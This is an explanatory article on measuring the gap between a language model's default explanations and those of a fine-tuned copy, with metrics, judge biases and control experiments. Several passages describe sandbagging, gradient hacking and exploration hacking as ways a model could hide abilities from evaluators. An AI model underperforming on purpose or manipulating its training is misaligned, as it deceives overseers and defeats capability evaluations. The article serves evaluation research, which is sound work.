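# Using a fine-tuned model's explanations as a reference for the best a model can give

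## What a fine-tuned reference is and what it is meant to reveal

People ask language models for explanations, such as why a program fails or why the model itself chose answer B over answer C. The model's explanation may be poorer than the best it could give. To find out how much poorer, an evaluator can train a copy of the model to explain as well as possible and compare its explanations with the original's. The copy's explanations serve as a fine-tuned reference, a standard for how well the model can explain. A default explanation is what the original writes when simply asked, with no special prompt or extra training. The explanation gap is the reference's score minus the default score, measured on cases not used in training.

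Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, and added a line such as "Hint: A" at the end. They ran each question with and without the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. The run without the hint is a counterfactual, meaning the same input with one thing changed. They then asked the untrained model what would happen to its answer without the hint and checked its replies against the records. The replies matched exactly in 8.9% of cases. The model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had balanced the set so that the hint changed roughly half of the answers. A copy trained on recorded results matched in 83.4% of cases.

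The same thing happens when models write out their reasoning freely. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions with misleading cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain wrong answer. When a cue swayed the model, its reasoning acknowledged the influence 8% of the time. After training on 3,352 examples, this rose to 43% on kinds of cue not included in the training.

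So the copy can often name the hint, and the original mostly doesn't, but these numbers alone don't show why. Li and colleagues describe their result in two different ways. In one place they write that explanation abilities "must be acquired via fine-tuning", and in another that fine-tuning is "essential to elicit" faithful explanations (ones that name what really influenced the output). If the copy acquired the ability in training, the original may have been giving the best explanation it could, but if training elicited an ability the original already had, the original's default explanation understated that ability.

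### How one trains the copy

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on demonstrations, example questions paired with good answers. Each step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the good answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. This doesn't require anyone to write a good explanation in advance, but someone must be able to recognise one.

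Either method can change all of the weights or train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones, which stay fixed. The adapter is convenient here because an evaluator can attach it to get an explanation and remove it to get the original model back. Explanations from an adapter can be nearly as good as those from full training. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe features of its own internal activity, a judging model scored the adapter version 76.0 out of 100 and the fully trained version 76.2.

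### Explanations of the world and explanations of oneself

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a mistake that Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, made when describing a short program. The program contains a function called randomNum, which multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down, and adds its second number, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, a mistake the paper found in 26 of 30 responses.

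The arithmetic above explains why "2 to 9" is wrong, which is an explanation of the world. An explanation of why Gemma wrote "2 to 9" is a self-explanation, an account of what caused the model's own output. Karvonen and colleagues looked for one by experiment. When they renamed the function's parameters from max and min to a and b, the mistake fell to 1 response in 30. Gemma's answer had followed the names, which suggest a range, rather than the arithmetic. This explanation is still at the level of behaviour, because it identifies a feature of the input that made the difference but not what happened inside the network.

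The two kinds of explanation are checked against different evidence. For explanations of the world, that evidence lies outside the model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 broke working programs and recorded what it had broken. Another model's critique of a broken program counted as valid if it was close in meaning to that record. A programmer or a stronger model can write good demonstrations for such a task.

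Knowing the subject well isn't enough to do that for a self-explanation. If a stronger model writes "I was misled by the parameter names" on Gemma's behalf, that is a guess about another model, and it needs a counterfactual run to support it. Karvonen and colleagues take their test labels only from the measured outcomes of experiments, even though their investigating model's written explanations often look compelling.

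Training a model to explain its own behaviour may also change that behaviour. This problem does not arise with a bug in a program, which stays the same however the model is trained. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The original model answers A with a hint and B without it, so the right explanation is that removing the hint changes the answer from A to B. After training, the copy answers B either way, so the explanation is still true of the original but false of the copy. Li and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by training only the explainer and keeping the original fixed as the model to be explained. They accept that this is no longer self-explanation in the strictest sense.

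### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding an ability

Greenblatt and colleagues give what they call informal definitions, which help specify what an evaluator is looking for. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example of translating single French words into English, a prompt to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations. A capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor if a prompt exists that brings it out but they do not know one.

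A model exhibits the ability to explain its answers if its default explanations are good. It possesses the ability if some reasonable request, such as "name anything in the question that pushed you towards your answer", gets good explanations out of it. A prompt that told the model how it had answered the same question without the hint would be the counterpart of the dictionary, because it would give the model the fact that the explanation was supposed to provide.

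Under these definitions, an evaluator can hardly ever show that a model lacks an ability, because the right prompt may be hard to find. Greenblatt and colleagues also deliberately limit "possess" to abilities that prompts can elicit, leaving out those that only fine-tuning would reveal. A fine-tuned reference can pick up both kinds, so a better score for the reference doesn't prove that the original model possessed the ability in their sense. The score may reflect a latent ability in a broader sense, one that was present before fine-tuning but did not show by default, or something the copy learned during fine-tuning.

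### Why a better prompt is not enough

An easier alternative to fine-tuning is to search for a better prompt. Any serious comparison should include the best prompted explanation found this way. But Greenblatt and colleagues note that prompting does not reliably bring out a model's best performance, even when the model has the capability. They cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, a detail few evaluators would have thought to vary. The best prompt found so far therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, and the search does not show how much better the model could do.

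Deliberate underperformance makes matters worse, because a model that is holding back can keep doing so under each new prompt. Evading a question in a test leaves the model's weights unchanged, but supervised fine-tuning changes them. The demonstration contains the frank explanation, and if the model gives it a low probability, the update raises that probability. This trains away a policy of evasion, along with anything else that keeps the model from giving the demonstrated answer. To preserve the policy, the model would have to influence its own updates, which is called gradient hacking. That seems to require detailed knowledge of how training changes its weights, which is much harder than writing a bland answer.

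Reinforcement learning gives less assurance, because training cannot reinforce the revealing explanation if the model never writes it. A model could in principle avoid writing it on purpose, which is called exploration hacking. Mixing in some demonstrations helps, if somebody can write them.

Practitioners have accepted the argument, at least for dangerous capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that major AI developers planned to fine-tune models as part of their evaluations. The argument also applies to explanations, provided that the demonstrations are correct and resemble the cases on which the evaluator will test. For self-explanations, this limits the method to influences that somebody can check by experiment. The method shows what a copy of the model can say after being trained to say it, not what the original is inclined to disclose.

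### Where an explanation gap can come from

If the fine-tuned copy clearly outperforms the original, the original may be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its real ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines sandbagging as a model concealing its true capabilities. In the hint case, this would mean that the original could have named the hint but gave a blander reason instead.

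A model may also score low because the evaluator asked the question badly, or because earlier training left the model with a habit of short, safe answers. Li and colleagues' figures suggest something like this. In a set where the hint changes about half of the answers, a model that always said "my answer would stay the same", and repeated that answer correctly, would match the record about half of the time. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 8.9%. Yet where the hint made no difference, the answer it predicted was right 96.4% of the time. Not knowing about the hint's effect cannot by itself explain a score so far below 50%, so some of the shortfall probably comes from how the model understood the question or worded its reply.

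The remaining possibility is that training taught the copy something the original could not do. In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, Llama almost never acknowledged a cue unprompted, so the researchers had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, write nearly all of the acknowledgements in the training data. The copy may have learned a way of talking about cues that the original never had. Karvonen and colleagues trained one model on records of another model's behaviour. It learned to predict that behaviour as well as the other model did after the same training, so the records alone were enough to teach the skill. In Li and colleagues' experiment with hints, however, the model being explained did have some advantage over an outsider. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain Qwen3-8B, reached 58.1%, while Qwen reached 83.4% when explaining itself.

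A gap may have all of these causes at once, and only a deliberate shortfall is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models on a single correct demonstration. The training restored full performance in every model their red team had built to underperform, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been built that way. Their tests used benchmark questions with clear right answers, and there is little reason to expect the causes to be easier to separate for explanations.

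The prompted explanation allows a partial separation. Writing $S$ for the score on the same held-out cases,

$$S_{\text{reference}} - S_{\text{default}} = (S_{\text{prompted}} - S_{\text{default}}) + (S_{\text{reference}} - S_{\text{prompted}}).$$

The first bracket is the gain from better prompting alone, so it can't be due to anything the model learned in fine-tuning. The second is harder to interpret because it can include deliberate withholding, habits that prompting can't change, and new learning, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributes.

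### Two ways for the reference to be wrong

The reference only estimates the model's best effort, and the estimate can be too low. Greenblatt and colleagues list the ordinary reasons for this. Supervised fine-tuning may need more demonstrations than the evaluator has, or fail to generalise beyond them, and reinforcement learning may never sample a good answer to reward. In their password-locking experiments, code critique was the task where training on high-quality demonstrations left the model performing well below its ability.

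Karvonen and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem. Training on yes-or-no questions about the effects of prompt edits made their models much better at predicting their own behaviour, but training on free-form explanations drawn from the same investigations gave mixed results. They scored the explanations with simulators, which are other models that use an explanation to predict the first model's behaviour. The trained explanations made weak simulators more accurate and strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. An evaluator who built a reference this way and used a strong simulator might find no gap between the reference and the default explanations, and conclude that the defaults were already as good as the model could make them. The yes-or-no results suggest that this conclusion would be wrong.

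The reference can also be too high. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that very large fine-tuning runs teach models new capabilities, and the copy's score then reflects abilities the original model lacked. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns of another problem, which arises when researchers compute labels once from the original model and never update them. During training, the copy's decisions may drift towards those labels, which raises its measured faithfulness even if its explanations reveal no more about its reasons.

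A small training set is less likely to teach the model something new, though how much less likely depends on what the examples contain. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary characters, each with random preferences about things like the ceiling height of a flat. Then they trained it on correct reports of 50 characters' preferences and tested it on the other 50 characters. The correlation between the weights it reported and the weights it actually used rose from .54 to .74. The reports did not contain the preferences being tested, so they cannot have taught the model those preferences directly. They may still have taught it how to express a preference in numbers. The case is also cleaner than most an auditor would meet, because the researchers had trained the preferences into the model.

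An evaluator who uses more demonstrations and trains for longer lowers the risk that the reference falls short of what the model could already do, but raises the risk that the fine-tuned copy learns something the original never knew.

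## How the two sets of explanations are compared and scored

An explanation gap is a difference between two scores, so its size depends on how the explanations are scored. Li and colleagues scored Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its internal features in two ways. In the first, a judging model compared each description with a reference description. The untrained model scored 40.1 out of 100 and a copy trained with an adapter scored 76.0, a gap of about 36 points. The second measured how well each description predicted where in a text the feature would become active. The untrained model scored 36.4 and the trained copy 45.6, a gap of about 9 points.

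### From held-out cases to a reported gap

The evaluator first fixes the set of cases: the questions, the hints, and the model's answers with and without each hint. The test set needs some new kinds of hint as well as new questions, because otherwise the copy may have learned only to mention the kinds of hint it was trained on. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning from which a second model could predict their answers. They used six kinds of cue for training and kept another six for testing only. They also cut every question to two options, so that a cue could only push an answer towards the suggested option or away from it.

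The original and the copy should both explain the original's recorded answers. If the copy explains its own answers instead, the evaluator needs to know how far those have moved. Guo and colleagues measure this with a score they call Behavioral Match. Write $x$ for a question containing a cue $C$, $x_{\setminus C}$ for the same question without it, and $y(\cdot)$ for a model's answer. Over a set $D$ of held-out cases,

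$$\text{BM} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,C)\in D} \mathbf{1}[y_{\text{copy}}(x)=y_{\text{orig}}(x)]\cdot\mathbf{1}[y_{\text{copy}}(x_{\setminus C})=y_{\text{orig}}(x_{\setminus C})].$$

Each bracket is 1 if the two models agree and 0 if they don't, so a case counts only when they agree both with and without the cue. If the models disagree on 10% of questions with the cue and on a different 10% without it, the match is 80%.

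The evaluator then collects three explanations for each case. The default explanation answers a plain question in fixed wording. For the prompted explanation, the evaluator should choose the prompt using separate practice cases, because if they try twenty prompts on the test cases and keep the best, its score will partly reflect luck. Hase and Potts tried four instructions on one of their models: to reason from general principles, to explain its reasoning exhaustively, to meet a published definition of faithfulness, and to pass a simulation test that the prompt described. Describing the test worked fairly well, although training still beat the best prompt by 25 points.

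One fine-tuned copy of the model may not be enough for the reference, since two training runs on the same data can give different results. Hase and Potts ran each experiment with five random seeds.

Before scoring, the evaluator shuffles the explanations and removes their labels, because model names can affect the scores. *BiasScope* (2026) lists, among the known biases of judging models, a tendency to assess identical content differently when a well-known model's name is attached. Even without names, the copy's explanations have a recognisable style that comes from its training. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that language models used as judges favour their own writing, which earlier work links to their ability to recognise it. It is therefore safer to choose a judge from a different family than both the model under test and the model that wrote the demonstrations, since the copy has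 learned that second model's style.

The same judge, with the same instructions, then scores all three sets on one scale.

### Closeness to a reference explanation

If a good explanation already exists, such as a record of the bug planted in a program, the obvious score is its similarity to the model's explanation. The score is averaged over all cases, with $s(e_i, r_i)$ denoting the similarity between the $i$-th explanation $e_i$ and its reference $r_i$. Li and colleagues used a judging model to rate similarity from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and its ratings agreed with human ratings 81.25% of the time.

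This score can't show that an explanation is better than the reference, because any departure from the reference lowers the score, even if it is an improvement. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the reference descriptions scored 100 by definition, but on a test of how well descriptions predicted the features' activity, they scored 43.3, while the trained copy's descriptions scored 45.6.

Karvonen and colleagues had a model judge whether free-form explanations of behaviour were correct, and found its judgements unreliable. The explanations often named something close to the cause that the experiments had identified, without matching it exactly. Untrained models also tended to write longer explanations with more guesses, which raises any score that counts how many true causes an explanation mentions. This makes the gap between untrained and fine-tuned models look smaller than it is, because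 an untrained model that lists five possible causes gets credit for the one that happens to be right.

The researchers resorted to cases with a single clear trigger, such as one phrase in the prompt, and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. All the trained models improved on this test. Karvonen and colleagues consider the result preliminary because the same automated process produced both the training data and the test.

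### Grades from a language-model judge

Often no reference explanation exists, so the evaluator has a language model grade each explanation by itself. This takes little effort, and it can work for explanations of the world. For example, a capable judge can check whether a program contains the bug that an explanation describes. A self-explanation is harder to grade. The judge can assess whether it is coherent and plausible, but the transcript may contain no sign of what actually caused the answer.

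An example from Karvonen and colleagues shows that a plausible explanation can mislead. They asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model picked it in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, that number fell to 4. A judge reading only the transcript would have no reason to doubt that the model picked the show because it was a hit.

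In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested how well plausibility can stand in for accuracy. They had people rate the plausibility of explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then compared the ratings with how well the explanations predicted the models' other answers. The correlation was 0.012, practically zero. The raters' correlation with one another was 0.388, so noisy ratings can't account for the result. An evaluator who trained a copy to please a judge, and then scored it with a similar judge, might find a large gap between the copy's scores and the original model's that reflected only a difference in plausibility.

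A narrower question makes the judge more useful. In their tests with hints, Karvonen and colleagues asked the judge only whether an explanation attributed the answer to the hint. They then checked the explanation's claim against the recorded results of removing the hint, so the judge didn't have to decide whether the claim was true.

### Exact match with a counterfactual result

It is possible to do without a judge entirely by asking the model for a short prediction in a fixed form, such as "my answer would change to B". The score is the share of cases in which the prediction $\hat e_i$ equals the recorded result $e_i$:

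$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat e_i = e_i].$$

Style doesn't affect this score as long as the reply is in the right form. But a model that uses the wrong form or misreads the question will score lower for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge, as seems to have happened with the untrained Qwen3-8B, which scored 8.9%.

The recorded results can be wrong too, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model picks A over B 60% of the time whether or not the hint is there. If the evaluator asks the question once with the hint and once without, the two answers will differ in 48% of cases ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$), even though the hint has no effect. Karvonen and colleagues therefore sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage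 points, counted it as having none if the change was 15 points or less, and excluded everything in between. This makes the labels reliable, but it leaves weak influences untested, and those may be harder for a model to report.

A removal test can also miss a cause that has a backup. If a question contains both a hint and a professor's remark pointing to A, and either is enough to sway the model, removing just one doesn't change the answer, so neither is recorded as having mattered.

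### Counterfactual simulatability

An explanation can be right about one hint without helping anyone predict what the model will do next. Counterfactual simulatability is a broader test of whether an explanation helps a simulator (a second model or a person) predict the first model's answers to related questions. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to also answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to get there, but it answered no.

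Chen and colleagues turned this into a score, which they call simulation precision. They generated related questions and kept the set $C^*$ of those for which the explanation implied some answer. If $h_e(x')$ is the answer a reader infers for question $x'$ and $o_{x'}$ is the answer the model gives,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}[h_e(x')=o_{x'}].$$

Models were made to argue for the answer they had not chosen, to check that the score could detect bad explanations. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2.

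Precision is a poor choice for detecting explanations that omit something, because it excludes every question on which the explanation is uninformative. "I weighed the options carefully" implies nothing about pork belly or anything else, so nearly all the questions are excluded and the explanation's emptiness doesn't lower its precision. Even with ordinary explanations, only 53% to 59% of the questions that language models generated for one dataset remained. Chen and colleagues separately report generality, which measures how varied the remaining questions are as one minus the average similarity between them. It had almost no correlation with precision.

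Precision also doesn't show how much the simulator could have predicted without the explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes that it is hard to ensure that people predict from the explanation rather than from their knowledge of the world. The usual remedy is to have the same simulator predict twice. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the simulator first sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question, then the same material with the explanation added.

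Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this design on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. In one task a model predicted whether a patient had heart disease, and the simulators then predicted its verdict on a patient who differed in one or two details. If $A_0$ is the simulators' accuracy without the explanation and $A_e$ their accuracy with it, the simulatability gain and its normalised version are

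$$\text{gain} = A_e - A_0, \qquad \text{NSG} = \frac{A_e - A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

NSG is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points and the NSG is one third. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and the NSG from 11.0% to 36.5%.

For an explanation gap, the baseline cancels as long as both sets explain the same answers by the same model:

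$$(A_{\text{reference}} - A_0) - (A_{\text{default}} - A_0) = A_{\text{reference}} - A_{\text{default}}.$$

The evaluator still needs $A_0$ to know whether either set of explanations helps at all. If the copy explains its own answers, the two sets have different baselines, which don't cancel, so each set must be scored against its own. Training can make a model's answers easier to predict even if its explanations are no better, as happened on two of Hase and Potts's datasets.

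**Leakage.** An explanation may simply give away the answer that the simulator is supposed to predict. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) found that human explanations did this about 85% of the time in one dataset and about 97% in another. Its remedy is to sort cases by whether the simulator can guess the answer from the explanation alone, work out the average gain in each group, and take the plain average of the two:

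$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{not leaking}}\right).$$

*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that giving leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight may not help when most explanations leak. When 97% leak, the other 3% carry half the weight. Asking about new questions avoids most of the problem. With hints, though, "without the hint I would have said B" is the information the evaluator wants, so the simulation test becomes another way of measuring exact match.

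If the new questions are too remote from the original, the simulator has to guess at information the explanation doesn't give. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, explaining that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the simulator also needs the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. If the questions are too easy, the simulator predicts the answers well without the explanation. Among their more general questions, Hase and Potts kept only those that the simulator and the model answered differently, so that the simulator couldn't simply use its own answer as its prediction.

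**The choice of simulator can change the result.** A weak simulator may fail to use a good explanation, and a strong one may predict well without it. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, whether the trained explanations counted as helpful depended on the simulator. Mayne and colleagues average over five simulators for this reason. Models can reasonably stand in for people as simulators. On one of Chen and colleagues' datasets, GPT-4 agreed with human simulators almost as well as the humans agreed with each other (0.486 against 0.504, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and models.

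Even a perfect explanation can't reach an NSG of 100% if the model's answers are partly random. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible NSG for two models by sampling them repeatedly. The maximum was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations reached 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, whose explanations reached 34.9%. Most of the shortfall from 100% therefore wasn't due to this randomness, and an evaluator could look for an explanation gap in that part.

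An average score can also hide misleading explanations. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. The reference explanations might have a higher average score than the default ones and still mislead more often, so this rate is worth reporting for both sets.

Long free-text answers are much harder to simulate. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that an explanation of one summary could not let a reader predict the exact wording of the next, although it might narrow the possibilities to summaries that mention, say, an opening ceremony. Chen and colleagues suggest showing the simulator the real output among several fakes and asking it to pick the real one. The fakes must be written carefully so that they break the rule the explanation states.

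### Length, style and confidence

Fine-tuning changes the style of a model's explanations as well as their content. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to produce reports with headings and numbered lists of causes. A judge biased toward headings could grade such a report higher than a plain paragraph with the same content.

The evidence suggests that formatting could seriously bias the scores. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judging models preferred text with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The order of the two answers made almost no difference, so an evaluator today probably gains more from making the formatting uniform than from swapping the order.

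Judges have other weaknesses that affect how they score explanations. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests them for biases including a preference for longer answers and a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning when the conclusion is right. The second matters here because the judge's task is to assess the reasoning. *BiasScope* adds a tendency to be swayed by authoritative phrases like "studies show". According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), judges that reason before giving a verdict are less affected by such biases, but their reasoning shouldn't be expected to reveal what swayed them. *The Silent Judge* planted misleading cues for judging models and found that their stated reasons rarely mentioned the cues.

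It makes more sense to give all three sets the same word limit and layout than to apply a crude penalty for length, because extra length can go with better content. In one of Hase and Potts's experiments, reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words on average, but when they trained on rewritten reasoning, faithfulness improved with hardly any change in length. Alternatively, the evaluator can have a separate model rewrite every explanation as a plain paragraph, then check a sample to make sure the rewriting hasn't added or dropped a cause. The evaluator can also test the judge by padding the default explanations with headings and sentences that add no information. If padding alone closes part of the gap, that part isn't due to what the explanations reveal.

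Confidence is harder to remove, because it can carry information. "The hint changed my answer" is a more definite claim than "the hint may have played some part", and more useful if true. Rewriting every explanation in the same tone would remove that difference. It is better to record how often each set's definite claims are wrong.

### The G-mean and a worked example

With hints, an explanation can fail by hiding an influence that was real or by claiming one that wasn't. The G-mean, which Hase and Potts use for this setting, combines the two. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of swayed answers whose explanations admit the influence. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of unswayed answers whose explanations don't claim any. The G-mean is

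$$G = \sqrt{\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}}.$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and a hint sways 200 of the answers. If the default explanations have a TPR of $40/200 = 0.20$ and a TNR of $792/800 = 0.99$, then $G = \sqrt{0.198} \approx 0.44$.

| Explanations | Admit influence (200 swayed) | Wrongly claim it (800 not swayed) | Accuracy | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never admit influence | 0 | 0 | 80.0% | 0 |
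| Default | 40 | 8 | 83.2% | 0.44 |
| Prompted | 90 | 32 | 85.8% | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuned reference | 160 | 80 | 88.0% | 0.85 |

A model whose explanations never acknowledge influence is correct on all 800 unswayed answers, which gives it 80% accuracy. Its G-mean is 0 because its TPR is 0. The reference's accuracy is less than 5 points higher than the default's, although its explanations acknowledge four times as many real influences.

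The explanation gap is 0.85 − 0.44, which is 0.40 when calculated from the unrounded scores. The better prompt closes 0.21 of the gap, and only training closes the other 0.19. An evaluator who had skipped the prompted explanations would have attributed the whole 0.40 to training.

The evaluator can use a bootstrap to compute an interval for these figures. Each round draws 1,000 cases at random from the 1,000, allowing repeats, and recomputes the gap. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. All three explanations of a case should stay together in each draw, since they concern the same answer. Hase and Potts resample the training runs as well as the cases. For right-or-wrong scores, Guo and colleagues also use McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one set is right and the other wrong.

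In the invented example, a rough calculation that treats the sets as independent gives intervals of 0.33 to 0.47 for the whole gap and 0.13 to 0.25 for the part that only training recovers. With 100 questions and 20 swayed answers, the second interval would be about 0 to 0.38. The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of swayed answers, and even a large test may have too few of them if hints rarely work.

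The G-mean also has a weakness. An explainer that claims influence at random in a share $r$ of all cases scores $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$, which reaches 0.5 when $r$ is one half. Random claims at that rate would therefore outscore the default explanations in the example, even though those mention influence in 20% of swayed cases and in only 1% of the others. A similar problem arose when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on free-form explanations and tested it on moral questions in which the user had offered an opinion. The share of explanations that cited the opinion as an influence rose from 1% to 84% where it had swayed the answer, and from 1% to 82% where it hadn't. Calculated from these shares, the G-mean rises from 0.10 to 0.39, although the explanations hardly distinguish the two kinds of case.

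The evaluator should therefore report both rates, along with the share of influenced answers whose explanations admit the influence minus the share of uninfluenced answers whose explanations claim it. Random claims score 0 on this difference. In the invented example, the default explanations score 0.19, the prompted ones 0.41 and the reference 0.70, so the prompt recovers 43% of the gap on this scale and 53% on the G-mean. Because the split is rough, these figures are less precise than two decimal places suggest. The counts also matter to someone reading a single explanation, because an admission of influence is right 83% of the time in the default explanations (40 of 48) and 67% of the time in the reference (160 of 240).

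### Control arms

Even a well-measured gap has several possible causes. Further training runs, called control arms, can narrow them down by repeating the fine-tuning with one thing changed in each.

One control is to give the same training to a model believed to be honest. This shows how much the training improves an honest model, as it sometimes did in Taylor and colleagues' tests. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that an honest model starts from the same prompted score of 0.66 and that training raises it to 0.78. Training alone would then account for 0.12 of the suspect model's 0.19 gain, leaving 0.07 to explain. With 1,000 answers from each model, a rough interval for that 0.07 still includes zero. The control works only if the honest model is about as capable as the suspect model and has as much room to improve. Researchers also need some reason to believe that the model is honest,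 which is easiest to get when they built both models themselves.

One control is to repeat the training on poor explanations. The evaluator keeps the length, layout and tone of the training examples but shuffles their claims about influence so that they no longer fit the cases. A copy trained this way learns what an admission of influence looks like and roughly how often to make one, but not when it is true. If half of the examples admit influence, the copy might do so at random about half the time and get a G-mean near 0.5. That would beat the default's 0.44 without any insight, so the evaluator also has to compare the reference's 0.85 with the shuffled copy's score. If the shuffled training raises a judge's grades as much as the real training did, the judge is probably responding to style. A fall in the score is less informative, because bad examples can teach a model to explain badly.

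The cross-model control trains a different model on the same data as the copy, then has it explain the original on the same held-out cases. Karvonen and colleagues gave both models 23,944 examples and identical training settings, and the two tied. After a tie, the gap between the original's explanations and the copy's is no evidence that the original had special knowledge of itself. A tie doesn't prove that it had none, since the copy may have knowledge that the test didn't require. If the copy does better than the other model, its advantage may come from access to its own workings, provided that the other model is equally capable and equally good at learning the format.

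Mayne and colleagues ran a version of the cross-model control that needs no training. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Simulators predicted slightly less well with the substitutes. The model's own explanations raised the NSG by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more. Most of the benefit in these tests came from information that another capable model could also supply, so a high simulatability score on its own is weak evidence that a model's explanation contains information only that model has.

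## Supervised fine-tuning on checked explanations

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a copy of the model whatever the training explanations contain, including their mistakes. If the explanations name the wrong causes, the copy will too, and its low score will reflect the data rather than the model's limits. An evaluator therefore needs thousands of explanations and a way to check them.

### Where the explanations come from

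A programmer or a stronger model can write the training examples for explanations of the world. But any self-explanations they write for the model are guesses until someone tests them, and a stronger model may also write self-explanations that the weaker model can't learn to imitate.

Researchers can instead start from measurements of the model. They can measure activity inside the network with an interpretability procedure, or use counterfactual runs, like the ones without the hint. A simple template can then turn each result into an explanation, such as "this part responds to city names", so producing tens of thousands of them takes little more than computing time.

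Researchers can also cause a behavior themselves, so that they know the correct explanation for it. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), researchers put a trait, such as speaking like a pirate, into the instructions that precede a conversation, collected a response, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a question and answer about the trait. The model in training saw the response but not the instructions. However, any reader could spot the pirate talk in the response, so a model can learn this task without learning anything about itself.

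### What the training loss can teach

Write $q$ for the question, including any transcript it refers to, and $e_1, \dots, e_n$ for the words of the target explanation (strictly, tokens, which are words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the copy to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(e_t \mid q, e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}).$$

The loss is large when the copy gives the target words a low probability. At each position, training raises the target word's score by an amount proportional to $1 - p(e_t)$ and lowers the other words' scores in proportion to their probabilities. If the copy already gives the target word a probability of 0.99, the scores barely change. Karvonen and colleagues apply the loss only to the explanation, not to the conversation before it.

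The copy can lower this loss in several ways. Suppose every target reads "Without the hint, my answer would", followed by "change" in half of the cases and "stay the same" in the other half. The copy soon learns the fixed opening as part of the format. If it has learned only that the two endings are equally common, its average loss at the first word of the ending is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. It might then learn a general prior about models, such as that hints change their answers more often on hard questions. If this lets it pick the right ending 70% of the time, and it gives its choice a probability of 0.7, the loss falls to 0.61. With 90% accuracy and a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.33. The copy might reach 90% by drawing on the processing behind its own answers, but an outside model with enough records might reach the same accuracy and loss.

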